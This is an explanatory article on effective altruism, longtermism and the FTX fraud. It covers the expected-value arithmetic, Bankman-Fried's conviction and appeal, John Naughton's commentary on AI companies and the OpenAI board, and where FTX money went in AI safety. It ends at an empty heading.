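# John Naughton on effective altruism, longtermism and the collapse of FTX

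## What are effective altruism and longtermism, and what happened at FTX?

John Naughton is an Irish-born academic and journalist who writes the technology column of the Observer, a London Sunday newspaper. CSaP's *Professor John Naughton*, his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, says that his background is in systems engineering and that he researches the internet's history and its effect on society. He is a senior research fellow at Cambridge and emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University. He also writes a daily blog and newsletter, Memex 1.1. He has written about effective altruism and longtermism, two related bodies of thought with a following among rich people in technology, and about Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave money to both until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

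### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with money or a career. Oxford philosophers began it around 2011, but its underlying argument comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer wrote the paper while refugees from the war in East Bengal were dying for lack of money that people in rich countries could easily have spared. He imagined someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer explained this by the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies no matter how far away the person in need is or how many other people could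 help but don't.

The obvious objection is that this demands too much, since there is always another child who needs help. Singer offered a weaker version, which lets people stop helping once they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. He thought even this would require people in rich countries to live very differently.

Singer had argued that people should give, and two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, built organisations around the separate problem of which charities they should give to. Giving What We Can, which they launched in 2009, asks members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most with it. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started in 2011, gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism began that year as a parent body for the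 two organisations. Its founders chose the name "effective altruism", which the whole movement then adopted.

Their case rested on how widely charities differ in the good they do per dollar. Ord's usual example was blindness. Training one guide dog in a rich country costs about $40,000, and he estimated that the same money could cure more than 2,000 people in poor countries through surgery for trachoma, an eye infection. Others in the movement later criticised that figure as too favourable to the surgery, but the general argument doesn't depend on it. If one charity does even ten times as much good per dollar as another, choosing between them matters more than doubling the gift.

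The same reasoning, applied to careers, led to the idea of earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. If it costs about $5,000 to save a life by handing out malaria nets, a graduate who joins a trading firm and gives away $200,000 a year saves about forty lives a year. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated a cost of that order of magnitude. MacAskill added that if the graduate turns down a job at a charity, someone nearly as good will probably take it, whereas the person who would otherwise have had the trading job would probably have given away very little. The argument assumes that the job itself does no great harm. 80,000 Hours was recommending earning to give as a long-term path for only a small minority of its readers by 2015, but Bankman-Fried had already taken the advice.

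### Longtermism and its arithmetic

The movement first focused mainly on global poverty and, to a lesser extent, the suffering of farm animals. During the 2010s, several of its leading thinkers turned to the distant future. Longtermism, in its moderate form, is the view that improving the very long-term future is *a* key moral priority. MacAskill defended this version in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that future people count morally, that there could be a great many of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go.

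The strong form makes the long-term future *the* key priority. Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill set it out in "The Case for Strong Longtermism". They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefit will come then. A moderate longtermist can keep giving most of her donations to malaria charities, but a strong longtermist who accepts the accompanying claim about duty can't, at least when the choice is one of the important ones, unless malaria nets are also close to the best way to help people living thousands of years from now.

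Most longtermist work concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include an extinction-level pandemic and a global tyranny from which humanity could never recover. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He attributed very little of this to natural causes. The largest risk, at about one in ten, was from advanced AI that is not aligned with human aims, followed by engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. He offered these as rough judgements, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

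Longtermists compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a trillion people may yet live if humanity survives, and that some project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Then:

1,000,000,000,000 future lives × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives in expectation

The reduction here is absolute, for example from a 10% risk to 9.9999%. If the project cost a billion dollars, it would cost $1,000 for each expected life saved, a fifth of the price assumed above for malaria nets. A trillion is a low figure in this literature. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the term "existential risk" into use, used a figure ten thousand times larger in a 2013 paper, counting only lives on Earth.

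The multiplication is simple, so any dispute must be about the premises behind it. There are at least five, and some of them change the answer a lot.

The longtermist argument assumes that future lives count in full, however far off they are. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now has about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of a life today. Longtermists reply that discounting makes sense for money, which can earn interest, but that suffering is no less bad for happening later. Many philosophers who reject longtermism agree on this point.

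A second, more contested premise of the sum is that it is a loss when people who would have had good lives never come to exist. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists suffers nothing. Someone who holds a simple version of that view will still count the deaths of the roughly eight billion people alive now, so a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation, compared with a million in the original sum. That is still a great deal of good, but at a cost of a billion dollars, the project saves far fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets do.

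The calculation also depends on the future being as large as assumed once the present danger has passed. The philosopher David Thorstad has made this objection to longtermists who think existential risk is high. If the chance of catastrophe stays at one in six in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about five centuries after this one. With ten billion births in each, that makes fifty billion people, and the one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth 50,000 lives. To get back to a trillion or more, longtermists need risk to fall steeply after a "time of perils" and then stay low. Some of them expect this, for instance because they think humanity will spread to other planets or learn to manage its technology.

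The one-in-a-million figure is itself hard to check. Trials can measure how many children survive after a village receives malaria nets, but not how far a research institute has shifted the probability of extinction. Well-meant work could also raise that probability, say by speeding up the technology it was intended to make safe.

Finally, the sum assumes that expected value is the right guide even when the probability of success is tiny. If followed without limit, this rule favours a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast enough future over the certain rescue of a million people. Philosophers call a willingness to follow it that far "fanaticism". Some longtermists avoid the problem by pointing to risks that are large. If the risk from AI is one in ten, as Ord estimates, it deserves attention even without counting astronomical future populations. That is a sensible reply, but people with no interest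 in longtermism could also accept this case for reducing existential risk.

### Bankman-Fried and FTX

In 2012, while visiting universities to talk about careers, MacAskill had lunch in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bankman-Fried cared about animal welfare and was considering working on it directly. MacAskill told him about earning to give. Bankman-Fried went to work at the Wall Street trading firm Jane Street and donated a large part of his pay. He left in 2017, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, which made its early money by buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it at a higher price in Asia.

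He set up FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019 with Gary Wang, a friend from his student days. FTX held deposits for customers who wanted to buy and sell cryptocurrency, took a fee on their trades, and promised them that the deposits were safe. The trading firm Alameda, by contrast, traded for its own profit and could risk its own money. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, and the following month FTX funded the launch of the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to longtermist causes.

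By then Alameda was already using FTX customers' money, which it got in two ways. In FTX's early days the exchange had trouble opening bank accounts, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda kept the money. Wang also testified that, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, he had altered FTX's software so that Alameda's account could fall below zero without being automatically liquidated, as any other trader's would have been. Alameda's credit line eventually reached $65 billion, which in effect let it withdraw whatever other people had deposited. When cryptocurrency prices fell in the middle of 2022 and lenders called in their loans to Alameda, it repaid them with FTX customers' money.

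FTX collapsed over nine days in November 2022. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets was FTT, a token FTX had issued. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars that FTX did not have on hand, and on 8 November it stopped paying them. Binance agreed to rescue FTX but backed out a day later. On 11 November FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned.

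Wang and two other senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. On 2 November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him on 28 March 2024 to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Larry Neumeister (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that, by Kaplan's accounting, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for money that victims might later recover.

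### The appeal and the repayments

Bankman-Fried based his appeal on that last point, arguing that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually be repaid in full. On 12 June 2026 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Manhattan rejected this argument and upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges held that prosecutors did not need to show that he intended anyone to lose money. The fraud was complete once he had moved customers' deposits to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". The panel relied partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, which confirmed that obtaining money through a material lie is fraud even if the person intends no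 loss.

He also wrote a separate motion for a new trial himself. In April 2026 he asked to withdraw it, telling Kaplan that he did not expect a fair hearing from him, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*. Kaplan denied it. In the week of the appeal ruling he applied for a presidential pardon, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported. On 10 September he petitioned the Supreme Court. He asks whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial for this kind of fraud, and whether so "crushing" a fine is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government's response was due on 16 November, and by early December there was no report that the Court had decided whether to take the case. From prison he maintains that he is innocent and that FTX suffered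 a run on the bank.

FTX's customers have recovered far more than most people expected in 2022. FTX (2026), which now exists to pay its creditors, announced a fifth round of payments, of about $900 million, starting on 31 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), that brought the total to 105% of customers' approved claims and 103% of approved general unsecured claims and digital-asset loans. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the cryptocurrency industry, notes that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic rose in value after the collapse, which substantially helped to fund the repayments.

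But 105% of a claim can be worth much less than what the customer lost, because the bankruptcy court fixed each claim in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, close to the bottom of the market. A customer who had one bitcoin at FTX has a claim of about $16,900 and has received about $17,700, while bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024. Some claims are still in dispute, and their holders may have received nothing so far. Bankman-Fried cites the repayments as proof that FTX was solvent all along, meaning that its assets exceeded its debts. But FTX had promised its customers something different, that their deposits were there and that they could withdraw them at any time.

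## What has John Naughton written about effective altruism, longtermism and Bankman-Fried?

Naughton published a column on longtermism in the Observer in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, but it was not available for this account, which relies mainly on his blog, Memex 1.1. There he comments on the news, recommends other people's essays and reprints the openings of his Observer columns. The most useful posts are from November 2023, when Bankman-Fried was convicted, the British government held its AI summit and OpenAI went through a boardroom crisis, all within three weeks. Naughton (2023) comments on all three events in *Wednesday 29 November, 2023*, a page that gathers three weeks of posts.

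In those posts he never uses the terms "effective altruism", "longtermism" or "TESCREAL", the acronym that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a bundle of beliefs that includes the first two, so his case has to come from what he wrote about the people and companies around these ideas. He may well use all three terms elsewhere, since Reletter's *Memex 1.1*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, lists 1,545 issues of the newsletter edition.

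### Bankman-Fried and the people who backed him

On 12 November 2023, ten days after the verdict, the Observer ran Naughton's column "The power of FOMO" ("fear of missing out"). It opens with Sequoia Capital, a leading Silicon Valley venture capital firm that had invested in FTX. On 22 September 2022, less than two months before the bankruptcy, Sequoia posted an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried on its website. Sequoia later deleted the profile, but Naughton, who calls the firm "the lead sucker", points readers to the copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

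Naughton gets two details wrong. He writes as if Sequoia removed the profile because of the verdict, but it had done so a year earlier, as FTX was failing. He also says that about $8 billion of investors' money was missing, but that was roughly what customers lost, and investors lost far less. The second error matters more because fear of missing out may explain why a venture capital firm didn't look hard enough at a fashionable company, but most of the missing money belonged to customers who thought they were making a deposit.

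In the profile, the journalist Adam Fisher wrote a lot about effective altruism. He described Bankman-Fried's lunch with MacAskill and treated Bankman-Fried's plan to give away his fortune as part of his appeal. But in the opening of the column, Naughton criticizes the investors who fell for Bankman-Fried and does not criticize effective altruism.

The next day he blogged a second explanation, from the Irish economist David McWilliams. Competition normally kills off bad businesses, but it stops working properly when interest rates are kept artificially low. Naughton concludes that "unicorns", private startups valued at more than $1 billion, can then survive far longer than they deserve, and he names WeWork and FTX as examples. The passage he quotes from McWilliams is only about WeWork, an office-subletting company that investors once valued at $47 billion and that never made a profit.

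Cheap money helps to explain why so much of it reached Bankman-Fried. American interest rates were close to zero when investors were putting their money into FTX, and they had risen sharply by the time it failed. But low rates don't explain why he took his customers' deposits, and FTX hid the shortfall in its accounts, whereas WeWork published its losses. Neither explanation gives effective altruism any role, since both would apply just as well to a founder who meant to keep all the money.

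### The board of OpenAI

A few days later, on 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruist organisations, and many commentators attributed the dismissal to the movement's fears about AI. Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

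Naughton wrote about Altman's dismissal in the Observer on 19 November, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew what had happened. He looked for the cause in the company's structure, in which a charity controlled a business that raised money from investors. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission of making AI that benefits humanity, but the business needed the investors' billions to build its models. He thought it would be hard to design an ownership structure with more built-in conflicts of interest. On 24 November, after Altman was reinstated, Naughton wrote on his blog that when ethical concerns conflict with the profit motive, "in neoliberal capitalism the latter always wins".

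He came closest to naming the movement on 29 November, when he referred to OpenAI's "'altruistic' Board". He was recommending an essay about the Hotel Kaiserhof in Berlin, where Hitler lived in the early 1930s and drove away much of its business. In September 1932 the hotel's parent company, whose board was mostly Jewish, met to discuss whether to throw him out. Naughton offered this as a counterpoint to the OpenAI directors' difficulty with their own "challenging resident". The comparison is more a dark joke than an argument. His quotation marks around "altruistic" could mean that he doubted the directors' altruism, or only that other people had been calling them altruists.

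The outcome at OpenAI fits his rule. Many of the employees who demanded Altman's return were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. But one company is weak evidence for "always", and the board may not have been defending an ethical position. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days between Altman's removal and his return, said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. If Naughton is right, though, his rule is bad news for anyone who hopes to make AI safer by joining the board of a company that builds it.

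### Existential risk and the Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Naughton's column that Sunday was headlined "AI is not the problem, prime minister – the corporations that control it are". He thought the summit's main purpose was to promote Sunak's claim to world leadership on the subject. He was kinder to President Biden, who he thought was at least planning to do something. Biden had just signed an executive order directing American government agencies to write guidance on the use of AI in areas such as housing, health care and criminal justice. But Naughton detected "a whiff of moral panic" in both the order and the summit.

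He was more direct on 10 November, after reading a satirical column by Robert Shrimsley in the Financial Times about a rival summit at which AI systems discuss how to regulate humans. Naughton thought the joke captured the awkward truth that humans are at present far more dangerous than supposedly intelligent machines and "pose genuinely existential risks to their species". So he doesn't dismiss existential risk. He may have had the climate in mind, since on 22 November he posted a chart showing that global temperature had briefly gone 2°C above its pre-industrial level, and wrote that the world was in the "end game" for global warming.

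Longtermists such as Ord would agree that the main danger comes from human activity, but they disagree with Naughton about which activity. Ord put the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Naughton's comparison also concerns the present, while Ord's estimates cover a hundred years. Someone could consistently hold that people were much more dangerous than machines in 2023 and that this might change by 2050. To answer Ord, Naughton would need a reason to think that AI will stay weak or easy to control, and he gives none in these posts.

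Naughton instead lists harms that he thinks deserve more attention. In a column of 19 November he argued that "Taylorism", the early twentieth-century system of timing and controlling workers' every movement, was returning, with algorithms replacing the stopwatch and one-sided contracts replacing coercion. He also recommended an essay by Alan Blackwell, a Cambridge computer scientist, who complained that coverage of the summit had missed the real problem with AI. Blackwell argued that AI produces "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk made without regard for whether it is true.

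### What technology's leaders believe

Naughton came closest to attacking longtermist ideas in a post on 15 November, in which he praised and quoted at length "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", an essay by the British science fiction writer Charlie Stross. Stross argues that technology billionaires took their picture of the future from novels they read in their teens. The novelists chose their ideas because they made good stories, but the billionaires mistook them for plans and are now rich enough to carry them out. They spend money on colonising Mars and on their own immortality while public infrastructure decays, and governments then make policy on the same assumptions. Stross's example is the Bletchley summit, where, in his view, AI companies' marketing collided with the obsessions of the rationalists, an online community that overlaps with effective altruism and has long worried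 about superintelligent machines.

Stross uses the term TESCREAL in the essay, but not in the passages that Naughton chose. Naughton himself described current technology bosses as "busily engaged in undermining democracy, turbocharging inequality and frying the planet". He acknowledged that some readers might call the essay a rant, and finished with "Great stuff." He warmly endorsed its general argument, but not necessarily every claim in it.

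Stross's argument is weak as an objection to longtermism, because an idea that a billionaire found in a novel can still be true. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill also give arguments that readers can check without knowing any science fiction. Stross's argument is a better objection to the billionaires' confidence in their forecasts. If they have no better grounds for those forecasts than the stories they grew up on, governments shouldn't defer to them.

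Naughton has repeatedly used Altman as an example of this kind of leader. On 27 November 2023 he recommended an old New Yorker profile in which Altman describes how he has prepared for an engineered pandemic, an attack by AI or a nuclear war. Altman had stockpiled guns, gold and gas masks, and his backup plan for a pandemic was to fly to the investor Peter Thiel's house in New Zealand. Naughton did not find it reassuring that the man who was supposed to deliver superintelligent machines was "all the while bleating about their dangers". It's a fair complaint about Altman, but it doesn't apply to effective altruists, since Altman has called their movement "incredibly flawed".

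Naughton (2025) made a similar complaint in *Wednesday 9 April*. He quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who said that Altman had spent years telling people that open-source language models were massively dangerous while constantly manoeuvring for position. Naughton added a story about a Hollywood publicist who, on hearing that Elvis Presley had died, called it a good career move. He was implying that Altman's warnings are good for business. They may be, because OpenAI would gain from restrictions on free rivals, but the warnings could still be correct.

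A few days earlier he had quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "technical arrogance" that overcame scientists when they saw what they could do with nuclear weapons. Naughton wrote that "the Sam Altmans of this world" had brought the remark to mind. The comparison is about the psychology of people who build powerful things. It is slightly at odds with his talk of moral panic in 2023, because nuclear weapons really could destroy cities. But a single remark does not show that he had changed his mind about the risks.

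### How the argument fits together

Together, the posts suggest an argument that Naughton doesn't set out in one place. A few companies control AI, and their need for profit will override any ethical aims their founders or directors profess. The people in charge tell grand stories about the future that serve their own interests, though they may sincerely believe them. Investors and politicians are too easily impressed by those stories. As a result, governments worry about what machines might one day do and pay too little attention to how companies already use them.

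Naughton's complaint is about power, and a longtermist could accept most of it. He does not discuss whether future people count as much as present ones, or whether it is sensible to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Many AI safety researchers say that commercial pressure is one of the main reasons to fear advanced AI, because companies in a race will release systems before they know how to control them. Naughton disagrees with these researchers when he treats the fear itself as a distraction.

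He isn't hostile to the technology itself. In April 2025 he said that Anthropic's Claude was the language model he mostly used, and that he was impressed by its explanation of why a mistaken date on his blog was funny. He has also remained interested in what governments should do. In *The six principles of AI*, an Observer column of 3 July, Naughton (2026) drafts a king's speech on AI for Andy Burnham, who was then expected to become prime minister. He presents it as advice on the place of AI in a democracy.

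## Did effective altruism contribute to the fraud, and how far did FTX money reach into AI safety?

Naughton attributed Bankman-Fried's rise to cheap money and investors' fear of missing out. Other critics blamed effective altruism. Some think the doctrine licensed the fraud, because people who care only about doing the most good will steal when they calculate that stealing does more good. Others complain more narrowly that the movement's leaders heard Bankman-Fried was dishonest and promoted him anyway. Many effective altruists reply that the movement merely took money from a man who turned out to be a criminal, as any charity might have. These claims need separate evidence, since the leaders could have ignored warnings even if their philosophy forbade fraud.

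### The double-or-nothing bet

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), a podcast recorded ten months before FTX failed, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, because otherwise people might have colonised the second one without the game. Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

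If the present Earth is worth 1, the expected value of a single round is:

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 again, so ten rounds bring it to about 1.22. But anything survives only if all ten rounds go well:

0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

That is about one chance in 840. In that case there would be 1,024 Earths, which pulls the average above 1. Another round always looks 2% better than quitting, so someone who follows expected value never has a reason to stop and is almost certain to lose everything.

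The result depends on valuing outcomes linearly, so that a second Earth is worth as much as the first. Few people value their own money that way, since a second million changes a life less than the first. Economists often model well-being as rising with the logarithm of wealth. Someone whose well-being rises this way would never stake everything, and at these odds would do best by betting 2% of their wealth each time.

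Bankman-Fried thought money for charity was different, because the world's problems are so large that the second billion can do about as much good as the first. He made this case in 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried high risk approach to crypto*, a 2022 podcast interview, and his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, largely agreed. Wiblin said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried was not alone in his appetite for risk, though Wiblin was discussing a donor's own fortune and not the Earth. Six days after the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours added a notice that it no longer endorsed him as an example.

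Many effective altruists reject the bet even if they accept expected value as a guide. Charities run out of their best opportunities, so doubling the money would do less than twice as much good. Bankman-Fried had become the largest single source of money committed to the movement's causes, so his ruin would do far more damage than a small donor's. Losing can also be worse than ending up with nothing. If a loss did additional harm worth just 5% of the stake, for instance to customers or to the movement's reputation, the expected value of a round would fall to 0.9955 times the stake, and by his own rule he should decline the bet. If the stake is the Earth, the bet carries a 49% chance of extinction, which longtermists say they want to prevent.

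Even someone who would take the bet could justify gambling with other people's deposits only if he also believed that promises and property matter only for their consequences, and that in this case the consequences favour taking the money.

### Whether the philosophy licensed theft

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, gave the most direct evidence that Bankman-Fried believed the first of these. She testified that he rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" because the only moral rule that mattered to him was maximising utility. She said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. She had a motive to blame him because she was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account fits the way he talked to Cowen.

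Bankman-Fried's messages after the collapse are harder to interpret. When Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, he said that a lot of it had. He may have meant that he never took effective altruism seriously, or that he had only pretended to respect ordinary moral rules. The second reading would support Ellison's account.

On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if the company had misused its customers' money, those responsible had entirely abandoned the movement's principles. He added that some of FTX's goodwill came from ideas he had spent his career promoting: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

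MacAskill gave a fuller view in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). He had worried that the trial might turn up a spreadsheet weighing the pros and cons of fraud, but it didn't, and he came to doubt that anyone had made such a calculation. He drew on work by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who studies white-collar criminals and finds that they often act thoughtlessly, after years of success with nobody to check them. MacAskill still thought the philosophy might have had an indirect influence, perhaps by encouraging Bankman-Fried to neglect downsides or by making him feel that his good deeds excused bad ones.

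MacAskill also argued that the fraud's expected consequences were so bad that no utilitarian could have justified it. This argument is weaker evidence about what Bankman-Fried was thinking, because an overconfident person can miscalculate the expected consequences.

Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, defends utilitarianism against the charge that it recommends such calculations. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) pointed readers to his argument. Chappell compares a utilitarian to an archer who knows that aiming straight at the target will probably miss, so she adjusts her aim in order to hit it. Similarly, people who know that calculations in favour of theft are usually wrong, and often self-serving, will do more good if they refuse to steal. Bankman-Fried knew this argument. MacAskill found an old Facebook thread where someone had shared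 an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar case, and Bankman-Fried had commented that it was obvious.

Chappell's reply works as a defence of the theory, but in practice the theory is safe only in the hands of people who distrust their own cleverness, and the movement was urging ambitious young people to think bigger. Daily Nous also published the view that effective altruism in practice is close enough to utilitarianism that nobody should be surprised when it departs from common-sense morality. Crooked Timber's *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* complains that utilitarians never hold a systematic post-mortem when their theory is implicated in a disaster. The doctrine probably made it easier for Bankman-Fried to rationalise what he did, but the evidence doesn't show that it motivated him.

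### The warnings from Alameda

The complaint about the movement's leaders has better evidence behind it. A week after the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that people in the movement had discussed Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. TIME's longer investigation in March 2023, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, drew on documents and interviews with seven people.

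Bankman-Fried had founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and nearly all the early staff came from the movement. Within months some of them realised the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and the other managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned, and threatened to leave if he refused. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and said he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to resign, and the managers left, as did about half of the 30 employees.

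TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, to Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, another large funder of the movement. One person who raised doubts about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness wrote that MacAskill had dismissed them as "rumor". But nobody has accused these leaders of a crime, and the people who warned them said their warnings were not about specific crimes. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, after the split.

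In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) explains why he went on to advise the Future Fund. People who had left Alameda had told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless and a bad manager, and they expected the company to fail. When Alameda flourished and leading investors backed FTX, MacAskill concluded that these critics had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of the critics seemed to agree, since they traded on FTX, accepted grants from the Future Fund or worked with it. Several people who had left Alameda confirmed MacAskill's account before he published it.

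That only partly explains his trust. Alameda's profits showed that Bankman-Fried could make money, which had no bearing on whether he lied. MacAskill's summary also omits the dishonesty allegations that TIME reported, as a reader pointed out beneath his post. Another reader noted that former critics had a financial reason to make peace with FTX.

One of the employees who quit in 2018 gives a more mixed account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. The employee describes Bankman-Fried as a bad boss who kept poor accounts, but says he let them tell applicants not to join and paid out a share in the firm that the two had agreed only informally. Even people who suspected trouble did not foresee a fraud. In November 2021, a commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated that FTX customers faced a 10% annual risk of losing their money, but the commenter was thinking of hackers and bad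 investments. The commenter lost some savings in the bankruptcy.

Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The charity later reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud, but it did not publish the full findings. The reported finding addresses complicity, but not whether people were right to trust Bankman-Fried. In 2022, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter, asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

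Since then MacAskill has put more weight on oversight than on character. He told Clearer Thinking that he now assumes effective altruists are no more honest than other people unless he has good evidence otherwise. He had previously taken veganism and large donations as signs of integrity.

### Whether the movement only took the money

*Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, a post on the movement's online forum, argues that effective altruists were not important enough to FTX to be responsible for its fall. FTX agreed to pay $210 million to put its name on an e-sports team, more than it ever gave to effective altruism.

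But the movement also helped Bankman-Fried considerably. According to TIME, two effective altruist donors supplied Alameda's first capital. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent it cryptocurrency worth $110 million. Sources told the magazine that raising such sums elsewhere would have taken months and meant accepting worse terms. FTX later advertised its founder's wish to do good.

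Ryan Carey, an effective altruist who joined the discussion beneath MacAskill's post, argues that the movement contributed people, money, publicity and ideology to the fraud. He adds that effective altruists, perhaps a millionth of the world's population, have committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That comparison rests on one case, which could reflect bad luck rather than a dangerous culture. His list of contributions is more persuasive, because the movement did help to build the company and its founder's reputation, even though almost nobody in it knew what the founder was doing with the deposits.

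### Where the money went

The Future Fund said at its launch that it might give away up to $1 billion in its first year. It had given more than $160 million by the time its staff resigned in November 2022. About a fifth went to organisations connected to MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the fund. TIME lists $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.2 million for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

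FTX put far more money into AI as an investor than as a donor. The New York Times counted more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put into AI companies, laboratories and researchers, of which $500 million went into a single investment in Anthropic. If nearly all of the remaining $30 million or so came from the Future Fund, it made up somewhat under a fifth of the fund's total. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, received $6.5 million. The fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its staff's estimates of the danger from AI, but it collapsed before awarding them.

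American law allows a bankrupt company's estate to reclaim some of the gifts it made before it failed, because the money should have gone to its creditors. In December 2023 Effective Ventures agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue their designers' aims, had already promised to return its $1.25 million, saying that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

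The Anthropic investment turned out better for those customers. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021 with a stated focus on safety, and FTX's money made up most of the $580 million it raised in April 2022. The shares carried no voting rights. In 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold them in two stages for about $1.3 billion, too early to benefit from most of Anthropic's growth.

### Gebru's charge

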